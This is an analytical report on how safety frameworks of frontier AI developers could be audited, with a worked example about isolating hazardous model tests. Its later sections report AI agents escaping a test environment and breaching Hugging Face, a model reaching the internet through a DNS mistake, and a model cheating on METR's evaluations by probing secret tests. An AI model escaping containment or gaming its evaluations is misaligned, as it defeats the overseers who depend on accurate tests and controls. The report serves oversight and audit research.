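Other controls have the same limitation. The control on outputs requires a company to filter or block unwanted behaviour according to its own policies and applicable law, so the company largely decides what "unwanted" means. Another reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." The auditor is supposed to look at the model's refusals, its output filters and the documents describing its limits, but the control doesn't define "boundaries" in measurable terms. The Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and to adapt the procedures as technology and rules change.

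The matrix also calls for an independent audit at least once a year. To check this, the auditor collects existing reports, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and confirms that they cover the training environments and data pipelines. This is useful because a company could otherwise present an audit of its customer website as an audit of its AI. But a report with the right scope could contain nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

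### What developers' safety frameworks share

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, before any law required them to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it first proposed this kind of policy. It finds nine common elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
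|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

The last element matters because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. If testers ask a question once and accept a refusal, they learn little about what a determined user could get from the model after a week of attempts.

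The most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. But developers define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic, in the version METR examined, asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. Microsoft refers to "meaningful uplift" and distinguishes between experts and people with moderate skills. All four could run the same experiment on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

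METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more exact version might look like. It is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and any company may copy it. A model reaches one risk tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have enough security to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

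The sample's safeguards for biology require the developer to verify that thousands of hours of attacks have failed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method of getting past the safeguards on dangerous requests in general. An auditor could readily check this by asking for the attackers' time records, confirming who they were and reading their findings.

METR also covers models that a company uses only internally. If a model could carry out day-long machine-learning projects, or more than double researchers' speed, the company must limit and monitor the model's access to important work. It must also write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the model will not sabotage the company or accelerate AI progress unsafely. The company's governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the safety case.

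METR warns that the measures listed in its sample may not be sufficient for their tiers, that it does not always explain how to measure a tier, and that the sample doesn't necessarily represent its ideal framework. An auditor could use parts of the sample to write criteria, but would need some other basis for claiming that a company meeting them was safe.

### How much the frameworks promise

METR checks whether a topic appears in a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each company promises about each topic. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they assessed the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them,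 treating them, and governing the process.

Each framework received a score on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. A score of 25% meant that the company gave limited information, and 75% meant that it gave substantial detail with minor gaps. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher initially assessed three of the groups, and another assessed governance. Two more researchers then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team combined the scores into weighted averages.

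Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The low scores do not prove that the companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding benchmark and read only the frameworks, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score poorly. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging whether it was wise, so Birchall, the invented developer with the lax threshold, could score as well as the more cautious Ashdown. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, whose rating considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

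The study's scores help explain why the frameworks are difficult to audit. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All twelve scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

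The frameworks also differ widely on audits. The table shows the eight companies whose provisions on external audit the study discusses:

| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
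| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

G42 earned its 90% by promising yearly outside audits of compliance with its framework and outside advice on its tests and safeguards. SaferAI helped write that framework, which Stelling and colleagues disclose, but the connection is a reason to check G42's scores against the published reasoning. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside checks of security and safeguards but no audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind said it might use outside experts but did not commit to an audit.

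These scores rate promises to hold audits, whether or not the audits took place. Like the yearly audit in Illinois, the reviews that G42 and Anthropic promised would mainly check whether each company had followed its own document.

Some of the documents have also changed. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that December, and released version 3 of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development because of inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 34% score partly reflected the earlier commitment to pause, so it does not describe Anthropic's current policy.

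xAI had changed its framework earlier. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. The Grok 4 model, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. Because California requires yearly reviews, other scores from 2025 may also be out of date. An auditor would need to establish which version applied on each day of the period under review.

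### Where the catalogues overlap and where they stop

The following table compares what the documents contain. The column for the AI Controls Matrix covers its domains on audit and application security.

| Area | COSO's guidance | AI Controls Matrix | NIST's overlay outline | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Access limits; approval of changes to settings | Signed model files; protected interfaces; fixes for known flaws | Least privilege; monitoring; measures against data theft | Security for weights in 11 of 12 |
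| Data | Records of sources; limits on personal data | Dataset licences; privacy evaluations | Limits on access; checks for tampering | Not a common element; METR's sample filters hazardous data |
| Dangerous-capability testing | None; tests concern accuracy and misuse of the tool | Adversarial testing, with no set pass mark | None; tests concern attacks on the system | Thresholds in 9 of 12, mostly without numbers |
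| Internal use of models | Rules for staff and business tools | Boundaries for agents | Access limits for agents and other programs | Uneven; METR's sample requires a safety case |
| Incident response | Notification, analysis of causes, reversal of changes | Metrics that help to trace incidents | Alerts to suitable staff | Uneven; NVIDIA promises regular drills |
| Board oversight | Regular reports on use, risks and incidents | Senior approval of audit policies | Assumes that a risk process exists | OpenAI and Naver score 90%; nine score 10% or less |

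The general catalogues are strongest on security and change control. An auditor could credibly test how a developer protects its weights by combining NIST's access controls with the Alliance's check for signed model files. The test would also need to specify what kind of attacker the protection must withstand, because security that stops an ordinary criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind's framework uses a scale from the research organisation RAND for this purpose, and a shared catalogue could do the same.

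The catalogues are much weaker on tests for dangerous capabilities. The COSO and NIST documents include no such tests, and the Alliance's controls on testing let the developer set the criteria for accepting a model. An auditor needs to know at least what the test measures, how hard the testers must try and what result triggers a safeguard. Without those details, a developer can comply by running an easy test.

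Similarly, an auditor can easily confirm that a developer has an output filter to prevent misuse and tests it, but none of these general documents states how often the filter may fail or how much effort an attack should require. METR's "thousands of hours" is at least a number that someone can check, but it would need rules about the attackers' skill and what counts as a success, since amateurs could spend a thousand hours and miss something that an expert would find in a day.

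The catalogues also cover the internal use of models poorly. NIST's least-privilege control would limit what an AI agent could access inside a developer's network, and the Alliance's control would have the developer set boundaries for the agent. Neither control gives an auditor a way to judge whether the agent could evade its monitors or quietly damage safety research while staying within its permissions.

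The other practice that lacks usable detail is stopping the development or use of a system. COSO recommends set triggers for retraining a tool or restoring an earlier version, which suits a company that can go back to older software. Eight developers' frameworks include conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues scored none of the twelve frameworks above 50% for a clear policy on this. In its framework, xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. An auditor could not test that, just as one could not test the criterion of "appropriate scrutiny" for payments.

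### Extending an old catalogue or writing a new one

COSO argues that generative AI changes the conditions in which companies apply internal control, but not its foundations. Many companies already have staff who know COSO or SP 800-53, and auditors know what evidence to request. A developer could reuse its existing access records and approval logs instead of preparing a second set for a separate safety audit. NIST can also update the AI instructions in its overlays without revising the entire catalogue.

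The main objection is that older catalogues usually protect an organisation and its information, whereas severe AI risks often fall on outsiders. NIST's overlays are meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, while COSO starts from the organisation's own objectives. A developer could keep its weights secret, record every change and give its board excellent reports, and still release a model that helps a stranger make a weapon. More security controls would not fix this, because the model would be working as designed.

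COSO's framework could accommodate a new objective, such as preventing the release of a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. But the framework leaves the choice of objectives to each company. The extension would work as a common reference only if it specified the same safety objectives for every developer.

A new catalogue could begin with those objectives and add the best commitments that developers have already made. G42 has promised yearly outside audits. Naver has promised tests every three months, or sooner if a model's performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously, and OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse management's decisions. A developer would find it hard to call such measures impractical when a competitor had already committed to them.

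By Stelling and colleagues' measure, a framework made from the best existing provisions would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the group that includes capability thresholds. Companies can copy good provisions on who should decide and who should check, but they have much less to copy on when a model is too dangerous. A new catalogue might also prompt some developers to withdraw ambitious commitments, as Ashdown's lawyer might advise.

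Aviation and nuclear power improved their safety rules partly by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI accidents could be irreversible or global, which leaves less room to learn from them. This also favours writing controls for severe risks now, even if the first versions are imperfect, over waiting for the established catalogues to cover them.

The two approaches are compatible. Developers could use existing catalogues for security, changes to systems and reporting to the board, and a short new supplement for capability tests, safeguards against misuse, internal use and decisions to stop. The supplement could follow the form of a NIST overlay, with each new control placed beside the older ones it depends on. Its drafters would not have to rewrite hundreds of ordinary security controls and could concentrate on the parts that developers have not yet agreed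 on. They would still have to choose thresholds and revise them as models and tests improved.

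## How a safety promise becomes a control that can be tested

Suppose Ashdown, the more cautious of the two invented developers, adds a sentence to its safety framework: "We run hazardous model tests only in isolated computing environments." To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers give it hacking tools and let it try. If the test machine has a route to the internet, the model may attack somebody's real system, as models from two leading developers did in 2026.

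An auditor could not test this promise as it stands, because Ashdown has not said which tests are hazardous, how isolated an environment must be, or who must check.

### From the promise to a control

Ashdown starts with the control objective that, during a hazardous test, the model cannot exchange data with any system outside its test environment, except to send logs to a store that returns no data.

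Ashdown then defines a hazardous test as any run that uses a test suite on its list (which covers biological weapons, hacking and evading oversight), or any run of a model with its safeguards switched off. Two people applying this definition should classify the same run the same way.

The table sets Ashdown's control beside a vaguer one: "Teams should use appropriate isolation for sensitive evaluations where practicable, and document this as needed."

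| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Teams" | The head of test infrastructure, or a named deputy |
| Trigger | "Sensitive evaluations" | A request to start any hazardous test, as defined |
| Required action | "Appropriate isolation where practicable" | An engineer from outside the testing team tries to reach 20 outside addresses from inside the environment. The run may start only if all 20 attempts fail, and the settings stay locked until it ends |
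| Record | "As needed" | A register entry with the run number, model version, settings file, 20 results, engineer's name and time |
| Deadline | None | The connection test takes place no more than four hours before the run, and the entry is complete before the run starts |

Under the vague version, a team could run a hacking test on an ordinary office server and say that isolation was not practicable that day, and the auditor would have no grounds to disagree. The same run would be a deviation under the testable version.

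The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue for model developers includes a control that calls for running AI tools and plugins in isolated environments to prevent unintended contact with critical systems. The purpose is clear, but the control has no owner, trigger, record or deadline, so a developer that merely copied the wording into its framework would not have a control that an auditor could test.

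### Finding every test run

At the end of the year, Ashdown's register lists 6,000 hazardous runs. Before looking at any of them, the auditor needs to know whether the list is complete. The PCAOB wrote its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, for financial audits, and it doesn't bind AI safety auditors, but the same reasoning applies. According to the standard, an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that includes the omitted items. To find sales that a company never recorded, for example, an auditor might start from its shipping documents.

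Ashdown's equivalent of shipping documents is the log of every job on its computers. Usage records from the cloud provider that rents Ashdown those computers would be better evidence, if the provider sends them directly to the auditor. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, requires an auditor who relies on Ashdown's own log to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for isolation also include an inventory check, but that inventory lists components such as servers and plugins, so it could be complete and still omit hundreds of test runs.

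Suppose a research team ran 400 hacking tests on an ordinary cluster, with no isolation, and registered none of them. The true deviation rate would be 400 out of 6,400, or 6.25%. A random sample of 59 register entries would show nothing wrong, and by the arithmetic below the auditor would conclude that the rate was probably no higher than 5%. Checking all 6,000 entries would still miss the unregistered tests and would make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

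The missing runs are more likely to break the rule than the recorded ones, because people who skip the isolation when they are in a hurry will tend to skip the register too.

A hacking test may also never enter the register if the team labels it "debugging". The auditor should therefore search all of Ashdown's jobs, whatever their labels, for files from the hazardous test suites and for models without safeguards. Searching payment records might reveal a second cloud account. Even with these searches, the auditor could miss a test run on a researcher's own computer.

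If Ashdown refused to give the auditor the usage records, the auditor should withdraw or disclaim an opinion. In the rest of this example, Ashdown provides the records, and they match the 6,000 entries.

### Judging the design

The auditor examined the control's design the previous December, while Ashdown could still fix any faults before the audit period began. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, a *walkthrough* is usually enough to judge a design. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one case from beginning to end, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks questions at each step.

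In the walkthrough of a hacking test, the auditor noticed that the environment could download software from another of Ashdown's servers. That server could reach the internet, and it was not among the 20 addresses in the connection test. A model could therefore have reached the internet through the server even if engineers had done the connection test correctly before every run. Reading more register entries would not have revealed this, because every entry would have been correct. Ashdown closed the route and added the server to the connection test.

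The auditor also asked who could overrule the engineer. If the head of the testing team could order a run to go ahead after a failed connection test, the engineer would lack the authority the control depends on. The auditor has to check this by looking at reporting lines and at who has permission to start a run, because sampling is of little use here.

### What a clean sample can establish

Checking 6,000 runs by hand would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample. If a share *p* of all runs broke the rule, the chance that one random run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 10% of runs broke the rule, a sample of 25 would contain no violations about 7% of the time.

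The auditor looks for the deviation rate at which a clean sample would be an unlikely piece of luck, by convention a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs in the sample | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate | Equivalent among 6,000 runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 680 |
| 59 | 5.0% | About 300 |
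| 299 | 1.0% | About 60 |

The bound is approximately 3 divided by *n*, so halving it takes twice as many runs. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is very small: 59 clean runs out of 60,000 would give almost the same bound as 59 out of 6,000. The 95% means that an auditor who used this method on many companies would set the bound too low in no more than about 5% of cases, not that there is a 95% chance that this particular company is below the bound.

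These numbers are close to normal practice in financial audits. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a 5% deviation rate. Finding no deviations in a sample of 60 may be good enough, but finding two or more may not be. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large audit firms and calculated that their usual settings led to samples of between 22 and 59 when the auditor expected no deviations. The sample of 22 came from tolerating a 10% deviation rate at 90% confidence.

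The formula rests on three assumptions:

- *The draws are random and independent.* Every run must have the same chance of selection, which rules out letting Ashdown suggest convenient ones. Five of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed auditors to pick items haphazardly, without a random method, and only one of the five said that it required a larger sample in return. The formula does not strictly apply to such samples.
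- *The deviation rate is constant.* If all the trouble came in one hectic week in August, a sample of 59 from the whole year might include one run from that week, or none. The bound would still describe the year's average, but not August.
- *The auditor recognises every deviation in the sample.* An auditor who overlooked half of them would have a true bound of about 10% after 59 apparently clean runs, instead of 5%. A skilful forgery in the register could defeat a sample of any size.

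An accountant can often accept a 5% failure rate because a payment without a signature is usually still proper, and because the accountant also checks the accounts directly. The same rate is riskier for Ashdown because one of up to 300 hacking tests without a proper check could reach a hospital's network. The criteria should therefore state, before the audit starts, how much failure of each kind is acceptable. Under Ashdown's criteria, checks may be late or incomplete on up to 5% of runs, but no run may start with an open connection.

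Sampling is too weak to test the stricter rule, so Ashdown's auditor writes a short program to read the results of all 6,000 connection tests. The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item, for instance when they can automate the procedure. The program finds no run that started after an outside address had answered. The auditor still needs the sample, because the program cannot establish whether the engineers' records are true.

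### Inspecting the records and repeating the check

Under the PCAOB's rules, asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. Watching them perform it gives stronger evidence, inspecting documents gives stronger evidence still, and repeating the control independently gives the strongest. The PCAOB notes that watching covers only the moment of the visit, and that people may behave differently when an auditor is in the room.

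For each of the 59 sampled runs, the auditor compares the register entry with the computer's logs and checks whether the connection test took place in the four hours before the run, whether the engineer was from outside the testing team, and whether the settings stayed locked.

The auditor can answer these questions without reading the model's outputs, some of which may be dangerous. When auditors do need to read dangerous outputs, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "clean room", a computer system with no outside network access and no way to export data. The paper is about audit staff who work for the developer and report to its board, but an outside auditor would face the same problem.

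Next, the auditor repeats the check. Most of the original environments no longer exist, but Ashdown kept the settings files, so the auditor rebuilds each environment and tries to connect to the 20 addresses and to a few others that Ashdown did not know about in advance. This takes little computing power and doesn't require the model. The auditor must also confirm that each settings file is the one Ashdown used, by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the fingerprint in the log from the day of the run. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar comparison to confirm that the model a company released is the one it had tested for safety.

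An auditor can do none of this if the records are gone. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, an imaginary developer cannot properly investigate incidents because it had deleted key data under its normal retention rules. If Ashdown deleted network logs after 90 days, an auditor who arrived in January could not inspect most of the previous year's logs. If the auditor can perform neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative on a run, the PCAOB would ordinarily have the auditor count that run as a deviation, which prevents a company from improving its results by losing files.

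### Deciding what a deviation means

The auditor might come across any of the following:

| Finding | Deviation? | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| An address answered, so the engineer stopped the run, closed the route and repeated the test | No, the control worked | Notes the cause |
| The connection test took place nine hours before the run | Yes | Checks whether the settings changed in between |
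| The network log no longer exists | Ordinarily yes | Looks for other evidence and asks why |
| An engineer wrote the entry a week late and backdated it | Yes, and probably deliberate | Questions every entry by the same engineer |
| An address answered and the run went ahead | Yes, and the criteria allow none | Gives a qualified or adverse opinion |

The last finding is serious even if the model never used the open route. Under the PCAOB's rules on financial controls, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably have happened, not on whether it did. The cause of a failure also matters, and one backdated entry may be worse than several late tests because it casts doubt on records that otherwise look fine.

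In Ashdown's sample of 59, the auditor finds one connection test done nine hours before the run. The settings had not changed in between, so the run was isolated. But the test still counts as a deviation, which raises the upper bound from 5.0% to about 7.8%, above the 5% that the criteria tolerate for late checks.

Christensen and colleagues list three options for an auditor in this position: test more cases, test another control that would catch the same failure, or conclude that the control is ineffective. Two of the firms they surveyed allowed auditors to double the sample and accept the control if they found no further deviations. Ashdown's auditor draws 59 more runs and finds none. With one deviation in 118 runs, the upper bound on the deviation rate is about 4.0%.

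If a control failed 5% of the time, a single sample of 59 would wrongly pass it in 4.8% of cases. Allowing a second sample raises this slightly, to 5.6%. Repeated extensions would raise it further, so the auditor should decide at the outset how many to allow. A respondent at another firm was sceptical of extending the sample at all, because the larger sample would probably turn up more deviations.

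### When software performs the control

Ashdown could have its launch software run the connection test instead of the engineer, and block a hazardous run if any address responds. People sometimes forget steps, but software normally does the same thing each time. The PCAOB therefore lets auditors test an automated control once and rely on that result in later years if the control has not changed and the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.

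The auditor would try to start a hazardous test in an environment with an open connection and see whether the software refuses. The auditor would then spend most of the remaining work finding out who can edit or bypass the software, and whether anyone has. At a company where AI agents write and merge code, the auditor would check the agents' accounts as well.

When an automated control fails, it tends to fail for every run of the same kind. The launch software identifies hazardous tests by checking Ashdown's list of test suites. If someone writes a new hacking test and forgets to add it to the list, the software will let that test run anywhere, every time. A random sample could easily miss this if the new test was a small part of the year's work. Comparing the list with all the test suites Ashdown owns is more useful. The PCAOB gives a similar example of a program that calculates interest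 correctly but whose results depend on a table of rates.

A test result goes out of date faster at an AI developer. The PCAOB considers reliance on an earlier test result best suited to stable programs, such as purchased software that the company cannot alter. A developer that rewrites its test systems every month would need a new test after each relevant change.

### When the control changes during the year

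If Ashdown switched to the automated version on 1 July, it would have two controls that year, each covering about 3,000 runs. A sample of 59 from the whole year would include about 30 runs from before July, and 30 clean runs give an upper bound of 9.5%. To reach 5% for the engineers' version, the auditor needs 59 runs from the first half of the year. The auditor also needs to test the software separately for the second half.

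When a company replaces a financial control, the PCAOB lets the auditor ignore the old one if the opinion covers controls on a single date and the new control has operated long enough to test. But an auditor who wants to rely on controls throughout a period needs evidence for the entire period. A safety report should follow the stricter rule, because a control improved in July could not have stopped a model from getting out in March.

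The definitions can also change. If Ashdown adds a test suite to the hazardous list in September, the auditor should judge August's runs by the August list. The auditor should also find out why the list changed, since a company could shrink its list just before a busy month.

### When the control operates once or twice a year

Ashdown decides whether to release a major model perhaps twice a year. The sampling formula is almost useless here because two clean decisions give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate, and one gives 95%. The auditor can examine both decisions and so know whether Ashdown followed its rules that year, but two decisions are weak evidence about whether it will follow them next time.

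The PCAOB suggests examining every item when there are only a few of large value. Release decisions fit that description, and the auditor has time to study each one closely. Gomez and colleagues propose reading the full minutes of the board and its risk committee to see whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. They would also compare each decision with the company's numerical limits and look for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. The absence of such a case is not a deviation, since every model may have been below the limits, but it means that nobody has yet seen the control work when a model exceeds them.

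A drill can supply some of that evidence. Ashdown's board could agree to one in which the staff receive an invented test result above the danger threshold a few days before a planned launch. The auditor would watch whether they stop the launch, whom they tell and how long it takes. People may behave better in a drill than when real revenue is at stake, so the auditor should report that the evidence came from a drill.

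Even if a company recorded only two release decisions in a year, the auditor should check that none are missing. The company could avoid a decision by calling a new model a minor update, or by giving it to its own staff without a formal launch. The auditor should start from a list of every model that anyone began to use that year and check which ones should have triggered a decision.

### A conclusion the auditor could sign

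For the version of the control in which engineers perform the connection test all year, the auditor's conclusion might read:

> In our opinion, in all material respects, Ashdown's isolation control was suitably designed to prevent hazardous tests from starting in an environment with a working connection to outside systems, and it operated effectively from 1 January to 31 December, based on Ashdown's published criteria. We matched the 6,000 runs in Ashdown's register with usage records obtained directly from its cloud provider. We used a program to check the recorded result of every connection test and, for a random sample of 118 runs, inspected the records and repeated the test. For one sampled run, the connection test took place nine hours beforehand instead of within the required four, but the settings did not change in between. This opinion does not cover tests on computers outside the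 provider's records, Ashdown's choice of which tests to treat as hazardous, flaws in the isolation software that were unknown at the time, the safety of any model, or any date after 31 December.

A customer who saw only the first sentence might assume that no model could have escaped from one of Ashdown's tests. The exclusion for unknown flaws matters most here, because a model that is good at hacking might find a flaw even if all 20 connection attempts had failed before the run. The exclusion for hazardous tests leaves open whether Ashdown's list is long enough, which experts on dangerous capabilities would have to judge. The auditor also did no work on whether the models are safe.

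If the cloud provider's records had revealed the 400 unregistered hacking tests, the auditor could not have signed this paragraph. The criteria don't allow any run with an open connection, so the opinion would have been adverse even if all 6,000 registered runs had complied.

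## How far safety can be measured

Ashdown's auditor could sign an opinion on the isolation control without knowing whether any of Ashdown's models was safe. An auditor of a safety practice can assess whether staff followed the procedure, whether the control worked, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence is weaker for each of these questions than for the one before. Auditors can answer most questions about procedure from records. To judge whether a control works, they rely largely on tests, whose results may not hold in real use. To judge the remaining risk, someone has to estimate the chance of events that have rarely or never happened, and then decide how much of that risk other people should bear.

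### Procedure, effectiveness and risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), software inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert suggests that a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

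| Question | Applied to OpenAI's pause rule | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did staff pause the activity, or show that the alert was false, within 30 minutes? | Times of alerts and pauses |
| Effectiveness | Does the monitoring catch dangerous behaviour early enough to stop it? | Replays of past incidents, planted violations, simulated attacks |
| Risk | How likely is serious harm despite the monitoring, and is that low enough? | Estimates and expert judgement |

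To check whether staff followed the procedure, an auditor could compare the time of every serious alert in the year with the time of the pause. A pause after 50 minutes would be a deviation unless staff had already shown that the alert was false. Accountants would call this a test of operating effectiveness, but it does not show that the control prevented any harm.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the recorded breach of Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the monitoring would have detected that attack, but weaker evidence that it would detect the next one, because OpenAI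 knew what it was looking for and the recorded agents could not react to the new monitor. The replay also tested only the alert, not whether people would have acted on it.

In an earlier exercise, OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which a model working inside the company had taken actions its developers did not intend. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI reported that the ones they missed were all of low severity. An auditor would want to know how many cases there were and who judged the severity.

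In a September incident, a model's isolation failed during training, but the monitoring worked. The model used a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, to reach the live internet. According to Business Today, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Attestation does not establish whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. An auditor could confirm who made the decision and what information they had, but could not measure whether the risks were "sufficiently" minimized, just as an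 auditor of financial controls could not measure whether payments received "appropriate scrutiny".

### Why rare harms are hard to count

Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past journeys from which an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash. Because such catastrophes are rare, their absence so far is only weak evidence of how likely they are.

Ashdown's auditor used a sampling formula by which 299 clean runs support a failure rate no higher than 1%. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a year could have 1,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean runs, three times the company's yearly total.

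Most of the 1,000 failures might be trivial, such as a badly formatted file, and a simple count doesn't distinguish them from an attack on a hospital. The formula also assumes that runs fail independently, but copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so an unusual situation that causes one agent to fail may cause hundreds to fail on the same day.

Developers try to reduce the damage by adding further controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that another may prevent or limit the harm if one fails. If a second control stopped 99% of the 1,000 failures, only ten would get through. But a trick that defeats the first control may also defeat the second, and then nearly all 1,000 could get through. It is much easier for an auditor to test each layer separately than to find out how often they fail together.

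Some harms might not appear in any one developer's records. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that several models together could trigger a catastrophe, or that one model could contribute to it indirectly through a long chain of causes.

### Whether a result holds outside the test

Because severe harms are rare, developers test for warning signs, such as whether a model can complete long hacking tasks. Kasirzadeh judges such measurements by their *reliability* and *validity*. A test is reliable if repeating it gives a similar answer, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect two kinds of validity. A test has *construct validity* if its score reflects the quality in question, such as hacking skill, and *ecological validity* if its conditions are close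 enough to real use for the result to apply there.

METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a careful test can fall short. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task did not allow, to improve the score. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests of its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

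The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR gave an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a range of 75 to 350 minutes, with the top less than five times the bottom. With Sol's cheating attempts discarded, the top of its range was almost 900 times the bottom. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the problem to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

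Suppose a safety framework required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours. Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard method and above it under either alternative. An auditor could confirm that METR had followed its standard method and reported 11.3 hours correctly. A rule that fixed the treatment of cheating in advance would make results more reliable, because two evaluators would be more likely to reach similar numbers, but it would not make those numbers valid. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

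METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but an audit report should not present it as a measured result below a threshold.

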